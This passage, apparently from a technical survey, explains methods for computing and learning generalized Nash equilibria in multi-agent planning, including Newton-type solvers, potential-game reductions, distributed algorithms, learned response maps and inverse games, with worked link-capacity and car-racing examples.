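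The *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method*, by the same two researchers, avoids this second problem by testing each agent's curvature separately. It changes the matrix only if an agent fails the test, and uses a binary search to find nearly the smallest change that works. In Sankaranarayanan's game, both players pass, so an ordinary Newton step goes straight to (0, 0) if they may choose any real numbers. The method still moves away only from saddles where the agents affect each other weakly.

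Both solvers recheck each agent's curvature at the final solution. If every agent passes, the solution is a local GNE, though not necessarily a GNE.

### Eight simulated cars and six real ones

Zhang and Tsiotras tested their solver on simulated merges with two to eight cars, using 100 random scenarios and a limit of 30 iterations. It is an interior-point solver, so it can start from plans in which cars overlap. They report that it is more than four times faster than leading Newton and active-set solvers, but the benchmark compares it with RD3G, their own earlier solver. RD3G had controlled two miniature race cars at 29 plans per second.

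The solver converged less often as the number of cars grew, and a smaller share of the converged solutions passed the curvature test. The correction slightly reduced the share of runs that converged but significantly raised the share of converged solutions that passed, so more solutions passed overall. It also made the solver take slightly longer. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a car that must act on the result, because a planner can detect a failed run and fall back on another plan, whereas a saddle point looks like a valid answer.

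However, the merging benchmark doesn't test the correction under strong competition. As in the three-car race, each car's cost rewards its lead only through a difference in positions, which makes the benchmark a potential game in open-loop plans. With equal multipliers, the distance constraints also contribute nothing to A, so A is zero throughout.

In the hardware experiment, the solver controlled six miniature race cars. Zhang and Tsiotras gave the cars different target speeds to provoke overtaking and blocking, and represented each car as two circles that could not overlap another car's circles. The planner took 120 milliseconds per plan on average, or about eight plans per second, while a simpler controller followed the current plan, updating 100 times per second.

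Zhang and Tsiotras ran two solvers in parallel, one starting from zero controls and the other from a simulated drive along the track that ignored the other cars. Neither started from the previous plan, because a solver that does so may keep searching for a path between two cars when it could go around them. The experiment, which included a successful three-car overtake, is good evidence that joint planning for six fast cars is possible in real time. However, one planner controlled the whole fleet, so no car had to deal with an opponent that followed a different plan.

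### Reducing the game to one optimisation

In a potential game, a planner can minimise the potential function instead of solving the joint KKT system. *RAPID* (Jia, Bhatt and Mehr, 2023) uses a racing cost that makes this possible. Each agent's cost is minus its progress along the track, plus α times its squared distances to the other agents, summed over time. The distance between two agents is the same for both, so the potential function is minus the agents' total progress, plus α times the squared distance between each pair, with each pair counted once. A standard trajectory optimiser can minimise this function under all the constraints.

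Rewarding closeness encourages a trailing agent to catch up and a leading one to stay in front of its opponents, where it can block them. But in a one-step race on a line with α = 0.1, it also makes a leader's cost rise once its lead exceeds 5 metres. RAPID therefore uses a small α when opponents are far away and a larger one when they are near. In hardware tests, a drone using RAPID overtook two others that ran a reactive planner.

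An exact common function exists only if a change in agent 2's plan affects the slope of agent 1's cost exactly as much as a change in agent 1's plan affects the slope of agent 2's. Costs that reward a lead meet this condition in open-loop plans because both effects are zero. Pursuit violates it. For example, if a chaser's cost is (x1 − x2)² and an evader's is −(x1 − x2)², the two effects are −2 and 2.

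*PDO-Split* (Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) handles games that are close to potential games without ignoring the competitive part. The solver first computes a step from S alone, then repeatedly corrects it using A until it matches the full Newton step. It factorises S only once per Newton step, so each correction takes little computation. For the costs x1² + x1x2 and x2² − x1x2, every correction halves the remaining error. If the interaction terms were more than twice as large, the corrections would diverge. Zhang and colleagues report substantially faster solutions than earlier methods, especially with more agents, in problems that included eight-car races and six-vehicle merges.

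*α-RACER* (Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, 2024) learns an approximate common function from simulated races. Each car chooses five parameters of its driving policy, which control how closely the car follows its reference path, how fast it drives along the racing line, and how it overtakes and blocks. Training fits the function so that when one car alone changes its parameters, the function changes by about as much as that car's long-run reward. During a race, the planner picks the parameters that maximise this function. If the two changes never differ by more than α, no car can gain more than α by changing only its own parameters.

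This lets the cars' rewards depend directly on beating each other. In three-car simulations, the method won most races against opponents trained with iterated best response or with self-play reinforcement learning. But the game has no shared hard constraint, so the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium rather than a GNE. Instead, a lower-level controller keeps the cars apart, assuming that each car's neighbours hold their speed and lateral position, and the simulator slows down cars that come too close.

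### Agents that compute over a network

All these solvers need every agent's cost in one place. In a power market or communication network, the agents may be unwilling to share that information, or there may be too many of them. Yi and Pavel (2017), in *A distributed primal-dual algorithm for computation of generalized Nash equilibria*, let agents with shared linear constraints find the variational equilibrium by exchanging messages. Each agent knows only its own cost, its own limits and its own part of the shared constraint. On the link, each could start with a nominal half of the capacity and its own estimate of the price. In each round, an agent:

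1. adjusts its amount to lower its cost, counting its price estimate as a charge
2. adds the differences between its estimate and its neighbours' estimates to a running total
3. raises its estimate if it uses more than its nominal share, or lowers it if it uses less, with corrections that pull the neighbours' estimates together

The agents send each other only their price estimates and running totals. Each agent must also observe any decisions that directly affect its own cost, but there are none in the link example. The two agents on the link converge to (3/4, 1/4) with a common price of 1/2, and neither has to reveal its cost or its amount. Their total may exceed the capacity before they converge.

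Yi and Pavel prove convergence with fixed step sizes if the communication network is connected and F, the list of the agents' cost slopes, is Lipschitz continuous and strongly monotone. Lipschitz continuity limits how fast F can change. Strong monotonicity is stronger than strict monotonicity and requires (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ η‖x − y‖² for some fixed η > 0. The link satisfies this condition with η = 2, but Sankaranarayanan's game does not satisfy it.

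Curved constraints cause a further difficulty. The price then multiplies a slope that changes with the agents' actions, so the higher the price, the faster the equations can change. No fixed step size is safe for all prices. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (November 2026) avoids prices altogether. Each step reduces a penalty on constraint violations and also moves the agents down the slopes of their own costs, with a weight ε that shrinks over time. For a fixed ε on the link, with half the squared excess as the penalty, the method would settle at:

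| ε | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.773 | 0.273 | 1.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.752 | 0.252 | 1.005 |

In the networked version, each agent sends its neighbours an estimate of everyone's actions. With 100 agents who each choose one number and share one constraint, each message contains 100 numbers, compared with two in Yi and Pavel's method. Every agent must also know the whole shared constraint, though not the others' costs or private limits.

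The method needs strong monotonicity too, along with convex constraint functions and bounded action sets. The squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so cutting the distance tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps. Neither distributed guarantee covers collision-avoidance constraints, because they are not convex.

### Comparison with best-response iteration

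| | Best-response iteration | Joint KKT solver | Distributed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Each agent's best response to the others' plans | Every agent's cost and constraints, with their derivatives | Own cost and limits, and neighbours' messages |
| Work per step | One full optimisation per agent | One linear system or quadratic problem for all agents | A few simple updates per agent |
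| Main guarantee | Convergence for contractions and generalized potential games | Fast convergence from a good initial guess | Convergence for strongly monotone convex games |
| Equilibrium found on the link | Depends on order, start and damping | (3/4, 1/4) with equal multipliers | (3/4, 1/4) |

With dense linear algebra, one joint Newton step for eight cars takes about 512 times the work of a step for one car, while eight separate steps take only eight times as much. Sparse solvers reduce this difference, and best-response iteration needs many single-car steps for every car in every round. Best-response iteration has a clear advantage if the planner might run out of time, because under shared constraints a sequential run that starts without collisions stays free of them, while a joint solve that is stopped early may return a plan with a collision.

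A joint solver also makes it easier for separate agents to agree. If both agents on the link compute the variational equilibrium from the same costs, they get the same answer. With sequential best responses, two agents that each put themselves first take 1.5 in total. But if agent 2's model doubles agent 2's cost and agent 1's model does not, the joint solver has agent 1 take 3/4 and agent 2 take 1/3, which again exceeds the link's capacity.

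## Replacing another agent with a learned response

A joint solver needs every agent's cost function, and a car seldom has one for the driver beside it. It may, however, have recordings of how such drivers react. In February 2026, Rabbani and colleagues proposed using this kind of data to fit a response map, a function that takes one's own plan and returns the other agent's best response. The planner then solves two sets of conditions together:

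- its own KKT conditions, which treat the other agent's plan x2 as fixed
- the equation x2 = B2(x1), where B2 is the response map

The combined system does not include the other agent's cost or multipliers. In the spacing example with w = 2, robot 1's own condition is 4v1 − 2v2 = 2, and robot 2's response map is v2 = (v1 − 1)/2. Solving these together gives (v1, v2) = (1/3, −1/3), the same equilibrium as before. Best-response iteration approaches this point by alternating between the two robots, whereas the combined system only has to be solved once.

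### Keeping the map out of the optimisation

A more obvious use of the map would be to substitute it into an agent's own cost and minimise the result. In the spacing example, robot 1's cost then becomes (v1 − 1)²/2 + v1²/2 + v1²/4, which is lowest at v1 = 0.4, and robot 2 responds with −0.3. This is a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, solution. The slope of robot 1's cost now has an extra term because robot 1 accounts for how v2 changes with v1.

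| | v1 | v2 | Robot 1's cost | Robot 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| Robot 1 leads | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.300 | 0.330 |
| Both try to lead | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Robot 1 gains a little by leading, but its choice of 0.4 is not its best response to robot 2's choice of −0.3. The best response would be 0.35. The gain depends on robot 2 seeing robot 1's choice and adapting to it. If both robots plan as leaders, both do worse than at the Nash equilibrium.

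Adding the map as an ordinary constraint has the same effect as substituting it. If a solver minimises robot 1's cost over both v1 and v2, subject to v2 = (v1 − 1)/2, it also returns 0.4. The planner must therefore derive its own optimality conditions with v2 fixed before adding the equation. Rabbani and colleagues derive their system in this order, but they also describe the equation as a constraint within the planner's decision problem, and a programmer following that description could easily implement it the wrong way.

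If agent 1 led on the shared link of capacity 1, it would take all the capacity, because agent 2 always limits itself to what is left. The Nash version with an exact response map keeps the whole line of equilibria.

### When first-order conditions are enough

Rabbani and colleagues state that if the map is exact, every solution of the combined system is a local GNE. For the second agent, this follows from the definition of the map, which returns that agent's best response. For the first agent, they infer a local minimum from the KKT conditions alone. That step can fail, as in the example of the car behind an obstacle, where the conditions also hold at a local maximum.

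The step is valid and gives a global best response if the first agent's problem is convex once the other plan is fixed. It is also valid if the first agent's cost curves upward in every direction that its tight constraints leave open, but this guarantees only a local best response. The spacing example is convex, but a car's steering and distance constraint are not, so a planner for cars would have to check the curvature at each solution before calling it an equilibrium.

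### Map errors when the agents' options are independent

A map fitted to data will have some error. In March 2026, Rabbani and colleagues calculated how much this error affects their iterative method, in which the planner runs gradient descent on its own cost function with step size α and uses the map to predict the other agent's responses.

As before, the curvature of the planner's own cost must outweigh the other agent's reactions (μ > L12·L2). Let L1 be the greatest rate at which the slope of the planner's cost changes with its own strategy, and define:

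- m = μ − L12·L2
- L = L1 + L12·L2
- ρ = √(1 − 2αm + α²L²)

If m is positive and α is below 2m/L², then ρ is below 1. With an exact map, each round then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most ρ, so the iteration converges linearly from any starting point.

Now suppose the map is wrong by at most ε everywhere. A forecast error of ε changes the slope of the planner's cost by at most L12·ε, so each round adds at most αL12·ε to the distance. Later rounds shrink these additions by ρ, ρ² and so on, and the sum of that series limits the final error:

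- αL12·ε / (1 − ρ)

In the spacing example with w = 2, m is 4 − 1 = 3 and L is 4 + 1 = 5. The theorem also requires limits on the velocities, but these can be wide enough not to matter. With α = 0.12, ρ is 0.8 and the error is at most 1.2ε. If the map always returns a value ε too high, the two equations give v1 = 1/3 + 2ε/3, so the true error in robot 1's plan is 2ε/3.

The error stays proportional to ε for any w, but the factor grows as the penalty gets closer to a hard constraint. The table uses the step size with the smallest ρ in each row:

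| w | True shift in robot 1's plan | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67ε | 1.2ε |
| 18 | 4.7ε | 9.4ε |
| 98 | 24.7ε | 49.5ε |
| 998 | 250ε | 500ε |

With w = 998, a map error of 0.001 shifts both robots' planned velocities by about 0.25. The robots' separation changes by only about 0.0005, because the penalty tightly constrains the separation but only weakly constrains where the pair ends up.

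Rabbani and colleagues test the theorem on a simulated tug-of-war. Two players pull a cart in opposite directions for 15 steps, and the second player's pull follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1.8. In this game m ≈ 0.23, and ρ ≈ 0.93 at the chosen step size. With the exact curve, the iteration converged from several random starts at the predicted rate or faster.

They then replaced the curve with its tangent at zero. At the first player's maximum pull of 3, the tangent predicts a response of about 3.1, while the true response is about 1.75. The iteration no longer reached the equilibrium but stayed within the guaranteed distance of it. When they instead added constant errors of different sizes, the final deviation grew roughly in proportion to the error.

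### What a shared constraint changes

The theorem assumes independent feasible sets, so it does not cover shared constraints, which Rabbani and colleagues leave to future work. The shared-link problem is small enough to work out by hand, and the calculation shows that no similar bound can hold for it.

Agent 2's exact response is 1/2 if x1 ≤ 1/2, and 1 − x1 otherwise. Under its KKT conditions, agent 1 takes less than its ideal amount of 1 only if the link is full.

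Suppose the learned map is too high by a small amount ε everywhere. For any x1 of 1/2 or more, it predicts x2 = 1 − x1 + ε, so the total is 1 + ε, which exceeds the link's capacity. Agent 1 must therefore take less than 1/2, where the map predicts 1/2 + ε. The link must be full, because otherwise agent 1 would take 1. The only solution is (1/2 − ε, 1/2 + ε).

Suppose instead that the map is too low by ε. The predicted total is now below 1 for every x1, so the capacity limit never binds. Agent 1 takes its ideal amount of 1, and the only solution is (1, −ε). (If amounts cannot be negative, it is (1, 0).)

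An arbitrarily small error therefore moves the answer from one end of the equilibrium set to the other. With ε = 0.001, agent 1's cost is about 0.25 if the map is too high and zero if it is too low. More data does not help unless it removes the error entirely, because only the sign of the error matters.

A map that is too high in some places and too low in others can select any point on the line. If it is slightly too low when x1 is below 0.6 and slightly too high when x1 is above 0.6, the only solution is (0.6, 0.4), where the error is zero. If the signs of the errors are reversed, the system has three solutions, one at (0.6, 0.4) and one near each end of the line. The equilibrium then depends on where the fitted curve crosses the true one, which is unrelated to either agent's aims.

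The usual checks do not detect this. Rabbani and colleagues propose measuring how far the other agent's computed plan is from its true best response, but on the link this distance is exactly ε at both ends. The equilibrium gap is also tiny, about 0.000001 at one end and 0.001 at the other when ε is 0.001. Each answer is very close to a different equilibrium.

Requiring equal multipliers would select a single equilibrium, but a response map contains no multiplier for the other agent. A planner could let x2 differ from the map by up to ε. Every true equilibrium would then be a solution again, and the planner would need another rule to choose among them.

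### The racing test

Rabbani and colleagues tested their method in simulated races, where such a constraint matters. Two small cars raced on a quarter-circle track 1 metre wide. They started at most 0.7 metres apart and had to stay at least 0.25 metres apart. Each plan covered half a second in ten steps.

A neural network served as the second car's response map, taking that car's starting state and the first car's planned path and returning ten accelerations and steering angles. A model of the car's motion turned these into a path that always obeyed the car's dynamics. The predicted path sometimes broke the distance rule, because training only penalised violations. After training on 27,067 samples, the network typically predicted positions to within about 2.5 centimetres on validation data. In the worst case, its predicted path came within about 17 centimetres of the first car.

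The test used 1,200 new starting positions. The two comparison methods, best-response iteration and the joint solver DG-SQP, had access to the second car's cost and constraints.

| | Learned response | Best-response iteration | DG-SQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful solves | 70.0% | 88.4% | 62.0% |
| Successful solves that broke the distance rule | 7.14% | 8.39% | 0.81% |
| All starts solved without breaking it | 65.0% | 81.0% | 61.5% |
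| Median time | 0.84 s | 0.24 s | 0.70 s |
| 95th-percentile time | 2.2 s | 0.84 s | 7.3 s |

The third row follows from the first two. The learned version did well for a planner without access to the other car's cost, and it avoided DG-SQP's very long solves. When two methods both succeeded, the first car's cost was usually similar under each. The distance check counts any shortfall as a violation, however small, so the violation rates do not measure how dangerous the plans were.

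In 358 of the learned version's 360 failures, the solver reported that the problem was infeasible. The planner imposes both the network's prediction and the distance rule, and these can contradict each other. The same conflict occurs on the link when the map is too high. Near (0.7, 0.3), the map requires a total of 1 + ε but the capacity limit allows only 1, so a local solver that starts there may report infeasibility even though a solution exists near (1/2, 1/2).

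Rabbani and colleagues also note that a game like this may have no equilibrium from some starting points, but that probably explains only a minority of the failures. Best-response iteration succeeded in 221 more runs than the learned version, so it must have found a solution in at least 221 of the 360 runs where the learned version failed.

In the experiment, the learned planner typically took more than half a second to compute a plan covering half a second, although Rabbani and colleagues had not optimised their code. The cars never drove the plans, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the second car departed from the network's prediction.

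### Learning from games solved in advance

Another shortcut is to solve many games offline and learn to predict their outcomes. In *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this for two-car races on an L-shaped track. They used DG-SQP to solve 25-step games from random starting positions and recorded each car's lead at the end. They then trained a small network on about 1,800 samples to predict that lead from the two cars' starting states. If the solver found a start infeasible, they stored it with a low reward so that the network would learn to avoid it.

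During a race, the planner plans only ten steps ahead, using a forecast of the other car's path. It then adds the network's prediction of how a game starting from the end of that plan would turn out. Unlike an ordinary open-loop best response, this method gives a car a reason to block, because the planner can choose a plan that ends where the opponent will struggle to pass.

Kim and colleagues compared the learned prediction with a simple reward for being ahead at the end of the ten steps. The slower car started in front, with a speed profile 10% lower, and each match-up had 100 different starts:

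| Faster car | Slower car | Result for the faster car |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Won consistently, by 6.5 car lengths on average |
| Learned | Simple | Won every race, by 8.1 lengths on average |
| Simple | Learned | Lost every race, by 1.4 lengths on average |
| Simple | Simple | Won about half |

These differences are large, but better interaction may not explain all of them. The network also learned to prefer positions near the racing line, which the simple reward ignores, so part of the advantage could come from better driving. In addition, the planner received the opponent's actual planned path with some random noise added, which is more information than a real racer would have.

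The second experiment used an intersection without traffic lights, where both cars tried to maximise their combined progress. Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each of eight combinations of routes, with about 2,000 samples each, and ran 100 tests per combination. With the learned prediction, the planners had a feasible plan throughout the run in 97% to 100% of tests, and the cars never blocked each other permanently. With the simple reward, that share ranged from 0% to 95%, and in one combination the cars ended in gridlock every time.

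The learned prediction avoids gridlock by encoding which car should go first. Both cars used the same network and exchanged plans without delay, so they agreed on the order. A human driver would not use this network or exchange plans this way. The method also works only for two cars on the track or intersection used in training.

*Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* trains a network to return the equilibrium itself. The network's inputs are the quantities that change from one game to the next, such as the link's capacity or the cars' current positions. When each game has several equilibria, a network trained on solved games might average incompatible plans.

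Bemporad and Tatarenko therefore train the network to make the equilibrium gap small. Computing the gap exactly would require solving every agent's problem at each training step, so they first train a second set of networks to predict the lowest cost each agent can achieve given the others' plans. The trained network returns an approximate equilibrium several orders of magnitude faster than an online solver.

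The network's answer may violate the constraints slightly, because training penalises violations but doesn't rule them out. An extra optimisation can move the answer to the nearest joint plan that satisfies the constraints. The network also returns an answer when no equilibrium exists, and that answer is a compromise between keeping the equilibrium gap small and keeping the violations small.

This network needs retraining if the constraints change. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (Bemporad and Tatarenko, 2026) avoids this by fitting a substitute game to samples of the agents' best responses. Each agent's cost combines a convex function that all agents share with interaction terms that cancel between agents, as in the costs x1² + x1x2 and x2² − x1x2. This guarantees that the game is monotone whatever the data, so standard solvers can find a variational equilibrium after an engineer adds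 convex shared constraints.

However, the added constraints make units matter again, because the scale of an agent's cost cannot be inferred from its best responses. On the link, the same training data could lead to a variational equilibrium that gives agent 1 any amount between 1/2 and 1, depending on that scale.

### Asking agents for their responses

A learned map is expensive partly because it has to be accurate for every plan the solver might consider. Fabiani and Bemporad (2022), in *An active learning method for solving competitive multi-agent decision-making and control problems*, need accuracy only at the equilibrium. In their setting, an outside observer such as a grid operator can ask each agent how it would respond to a hypothetical plan. After some random questions, each round has three steps:

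1. Fit a linear function (plus a constant) to each agent's past responses.
2. Among the joint plans that satisfy the shared constraints, find the one at which each agent's plan is closest to its fitted response.
3. Ask every agent for its true response to this joint plan and add the answers to the data.

Fabiani and Bemporad prove that the joint plans converge to an exact equilibrium if the fitted functions converge and step 2 then has a single solution. Linear functions are enough because the questions concentrate around one point, and a linear function can match any response at a single point. The theorem doesn't give conditions under which the fitted functions converge, so a user can only check afterwards whether they did.

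One of the paper's tests has the same equilibria as the shared link. In 1,000 runs, the method returned (0.7, 0.3) every time it converged. A caption labels this result the normalized equilibrium, but it is only close to the variational equilibrium, which is at (3/4, 1/4).

The method can settle on one point because of the slopes of the fitted functions. Along the line of equilibria, each agent's true response is 1 minus the other's amount, so fits with the correct slopes would make every point on the line a solution of step 2. The actual fits had only one solution, so they matched the true responses at that point but had the wrong slopes around it. As with the learned response map, the fit determined which equilibrium the method reached.

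In another test, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 with costs −x1² + 2x1x2 and x2 − 2x1x2. This game has no equilibrium, and the fitted functions never converged. Failure to converge does not prove that no equilibrium exists, though. On ten control problems that had one, the method converged in 49.3% to 98.6% of 1,000 runs. These rates may overstate how reliably the method converges, because Fabiani and Bemporad chose problems on which it had succeeded at the first attempt.

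In three of four timing tests, the method took about 40 milliseconds, while TensCalc, a solver that is given every agent's cost function, took 300 or more. In the fourth, the method took 2.2 seconds and TensCalc took 1.3 milliseconds.

Agents may also give inaccurate answers, to protect their privacy or because they have not optimised carefully. Franci, Fabiani and Bemporad (2025) adapt the method to such answers in *Actively learning equilibria in Nash games with misleading information* by adding a proximal term to the fitting step and averaging over many samples. They prove convergence to an exact GNE under several further conditions on the fitting.

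In one test, ten electric vehicles scheduled their charging over 14 periods under a shared grid limit. With noisy answers, the original method did not converge, while the new one approached the equilibrium. Larger batches of samples made the new method more accurate but slower. By the end of a run, a round took about 2.8 seconds with one sample per vehicle and 53 seconds with 50.

The proof assumes that each agent's errors average to zero. A vehicle that always overstates its charging needs violates this assumption, and more samples would not correct the bias. Both versions also require agents that can answer dozens of hypothetical questions before anyone acts, which is possible for a charging controller but not for a driver in the next lane.

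## Inferring other agents' objectives and constraints

A planner cannot ask another driver how they would respond to hypothetical situations, but it can observe how they move. Solving an inverse game means using such observations to infer the agents' objectives, and sometimes their constraints, on the assumption that the agents are at an equilibrium. Fitting a response map to the same data would not recover the objectives, which the planner can also use to predict behaviour in a new game, such as after a lane closes.

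### A fit around a game

Let θ list the unknown quantities, such as another car's preferred speed and target lane. Let z(θ) be the solution of the GNEP with those values, including all plans and multipliers. If y is the observed motion and r picks out the part of z that sensors can measure, the problem is:

- minimise ‖y − r(z(θ))‖² over θ

This is an outer fit around an inner game, because checking a single θ means solving a whole GNEP. To improve its guess efficiently, the outer fit needs to know how the equilibrium shifts when θ changes. Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives*, get this from the equilibrium conditions:

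1. Solve the game for the current θ.
2. Set aside the constraints that have slack. Their multipliers are zero and stay zero after a small change in θ.
3. Write the remaining conditions as equations F(z, θ) = 0. They must still hold after the change, so (∂F/∂z)·(dz/dθ) = −∂F/∂θ. Solve this linear system for dz/dθ.
4. Use the chain rule to find the slope of the outer error, move θ a step downhill and start again.

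On the shared link of capacity 1, suppose an observer knows that the first agent's target is 1 but not the second agent's target, c. The second agent's cost is then (x2 − c)². If the link is full and both agents have the same multiplier, the equations are:

- 2x1 − 2 + λ = 0
- 2x2 − 2c + λ = 0
- x1 + x2 − 1 = 0

If c rises by a small amount d, all three conditions still hold only if x1 falls by d/2, x2 rises by d/2 and λ rises by d. Suppose the observer sees (3/4, 1/4) and first guesses c = 1, which gives the solution (1/2, 1/2). The squared error is 0.125, and its slope with respect to c is 1/2. With a step size of 1/2, the guess falls to 0.75, then to 0.625, and approaches 1/2.

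The linear system has a unique solution only if the matrix ∂F/∂z is invertible. Giving each agent its own multiplier for a shared constraint would make the matrix singular here, for the same reason that Newton's method fails on the link. Liu and colleagues assume one multiplier per shared constraint, and use a least-squares solution if the matrix is still singular.

### When a constraint hides the objective

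The answer c = 1/2 depends on the assumption of equal multipliers. The second agent's KKT condition at (3/4, 1/4) is λ2 = 2(c − 1/4), and without that assumption λ2 can be any nonnegative number. Every target of at least 1/4 therefore fits the observation perfectly, including the share the agent already has and the whole link.

The difference matters as soon as the first agent changes its share. If it drops to 1/2, the second agent takes c or 1/2, whichever is smaller, so the predicted reply can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. Watching the same division for longer does not narrow this range. An observation with spare capacity would reveal c, because the second agent then takes exactly that amount.

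Assuming equal multipliers removes the ambiguity by assuming which equilibrium the agents are playing. Suppose the second agent's true target is 1/2, but the agents have settled at (0.9, 0.1), which is also a GNE. The first agent's multiplier is 0.2, so the observer estimates the second agent's target c as 0.2. The observer would then expect the second agent to take 0.2 if the first moved back to 1/2, but it would actually take 1/2. The estimate also depends on the scale of the second agent's cost. At (3/4, 1/4), an observer who writes that cost as 2(x2 − c)² gets c = 3/8 instead of 1/2.

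### Estimating objectives while driving

Liu and colleagues built their estimator to run during an interaction. At every step, the planner fits the other cars' preferred speeds and target lanes to the last ten observations, starting from its previous estimate and taking at most 30 gradient steps. It then solves the game with the fitted values and applies the first control input.

They simulated merges from a ramp, with 100 runs for each number of cars. One comparison method, from *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021), leaves inequality constraints out of the fit, although the planner still enforces them. Another assumes throughout that each car's objective is to keep its initial lane and speed. The third predicts that every car will keep its current velocity. The table gives the number of runs with collisions and the full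 estimator's time per plan.

| Cars | Full estimator | Constraints left out of the fit | Objectives never updated | Constant velocity | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 44 | 0.29 s |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 43 | 0.68 s |

The advantage over constant-velocity forecasts is clear, but one collision against seven is weak evidence for ranking the two fitted versions. The error measurements are more informative. Leaving out the constraints made the errors in the fitted objectives four to six times larger but increased the errors in the predicted trajectories by only 2% to 6%, so a badly wrong objective can predict almost as well as a good one over a one-second horizon.

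Only the three-car version was fast enough for the 0.1-second time step. A neural network that supplied the initial guess cut the computing time for seven cars by more than 60%, but that version was still too slow. In hardware tests, a wheeled robot followed another robot and then a person without knowing their goals, and needed 0.035 seconds to compute each plan.

A single best estimate is risky when many objectives fit equally well. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a probability distribution over objectives. A neural network proposes objectives, and during training a game solver turns each proposal into trajectories that can be compared with recorded ones. The gradient passes through the solver as described above. During driving, the network proposes objectives without the solver and produces 1,000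 samples in about 7 milliseconds.

One test applies the capacity example to traffic. Two cars share a single lane, and the rear car must avoid a collision. If the rear car wants to go slower than the front car, its speed reveals its preference, and the estimated distribution of its preferred speed is narrow. If it wants to go faster, it has to match the front car's speed, and the distribution stays broad, close to what the network had learned about drivers in general.

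In their main test, a car approaches an intersection where an oncoming car may go straight or turn left. Until the other car starts to turn, both explanations fit its motion. A maximum-likelihood planner may settle on "straight" and drive on. Jain and colleagues' planner weighs both possibilities. In the most dangerous trials, where the other car turned left and arrived first, the collision rates were:

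- 0.0% when the planner used the whole distribution
- 0.78% when it used only the most probable objective
- 17.05% with the maximum-likelihood method of Liu and colleagues
- 17.83% when the planner ignored the other car's motion and drew an objective at random from the general distribution

The last two rates are nearly the same, so observing the other car barely helped the maximum-likelihood planner. A "collision" here means that the cars came closer than they ever did when the planner knew the true goal, which need not involve contact. The test opponents came from the same distribution as the training data. This favours the method, because the planner can rely only on what it learned from that distribution while the other car's motion is uninformative.

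Adding camera images lowered the rate further, from 1.57% to zero, in a simulation where blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. A turn signal would be the realistic equivalent of the car's color.

A planner can also choose its actions to learn more about other agents. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a leader chooses the trajectory for which the follower's predicted responses differ most between candidate objectives. In simulation, this identified the follower's objective faster than random movements did. On the link, the first agent could retreat from 3/4 to 1/2 and observe the second agent's response. This would reveal any target below 1/2, but would raise the first agent's cost from 0.0625 to 0.25 during the test.

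### Costs from complete observations

An observer with complete, accurate data can infer costs without solving the inner game. Allen, Dickerson and Gabriel (2021), in *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games*, insert the observed actions into the KKT conditions and choose the costs and multipliers that come closest to satisfying them. They apply this method to drivers on a road network with shared capacity limits, assuming equal multipliers. The fit is then a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

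In one example, ten players travelled between all pairs of junctions on a grid with 48 one-way roads. Each road had a base travel time and a congestion cost, both drawn at random between 2 and 10. The fitted values reproduced the traffic almost exactly. The fitted congestion costs were off by about 0.4 on a typical road, but the fitted base times were off by about 3.2, roughly as much as new random draws would have been.

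One reason is that some changes in base times cannot affect anyone's choice of route. Suppose every road out of a junction takes a minute longer and every road into it takes a minute less. Trips through the junction still take the same time, while trips that start there take a minute longer by every route and trips that end there take a minute less. No driver has a reason to switch routes, so no amount of traffic data from this network could reveal the change. A planner using the wrong base times would still forecast traffic correctly if the capacities changed, but could be wrong about whether drivers would use a new road.

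*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (Ren and Kamgarpour, 2026) separates an agent's objective from the effect of constraints on its behaviour. A car may turn sharply because its intended route bends or because another car is in the way. The method applies to games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and starts from the agents' complete feedback rules and known shared constraints. It first finds costs that would explain the behaviour without constraints, then computes the multipliers and subtracts their effect. On the link, the second agent at 1/4 behaves like an unconstrained agent with a target of 1/4. If the multiplier is λ, its real target is 1/4 + λ/2.

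In 100 random three-player games, the fitted costs closely reproduced the original rules and trajectories. Ren and Kamgarpour again assume equal multipliers, and they note that both steps may have several solutions. They also study how well fitted costs transfer to agents with slightly different dynamics, but only in games without constraints, because the multiplier problem is too poorly behaved for their analysis.

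A forecast can be wrong even when the inferred costs are correct. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) notes that the game with the fitted costs may have several equilibria, and the observed behaviour is only one of them.

### Inferring the constraint as well

An observer may not know the constraint either. If the agents' targets on the link are known to be 1 and 1/2, observing (3/4, 1/4) shows that both agents are constrained. The constraint could be a shared limit of 1 on their total or a separate limit on each agent. A second observation at (0.7, 0.3) would favour the shared limit, since the total is again 1. If the targets are also unknown, the agents may want 3/4 and 1/4 and face no limit.

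Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, infer constraints that depend on several agents, such as a minimum distance between them. They use mixed-integer linear programs to search for constraints under which the observed trajectories satisfy every agent's KKT conditions. They prove that the method labels situations as safe or unsafe correctly, assuming the demonstrations are local Nash equilibria. Some situations may get neither label, and a cautious planner would avoid those.

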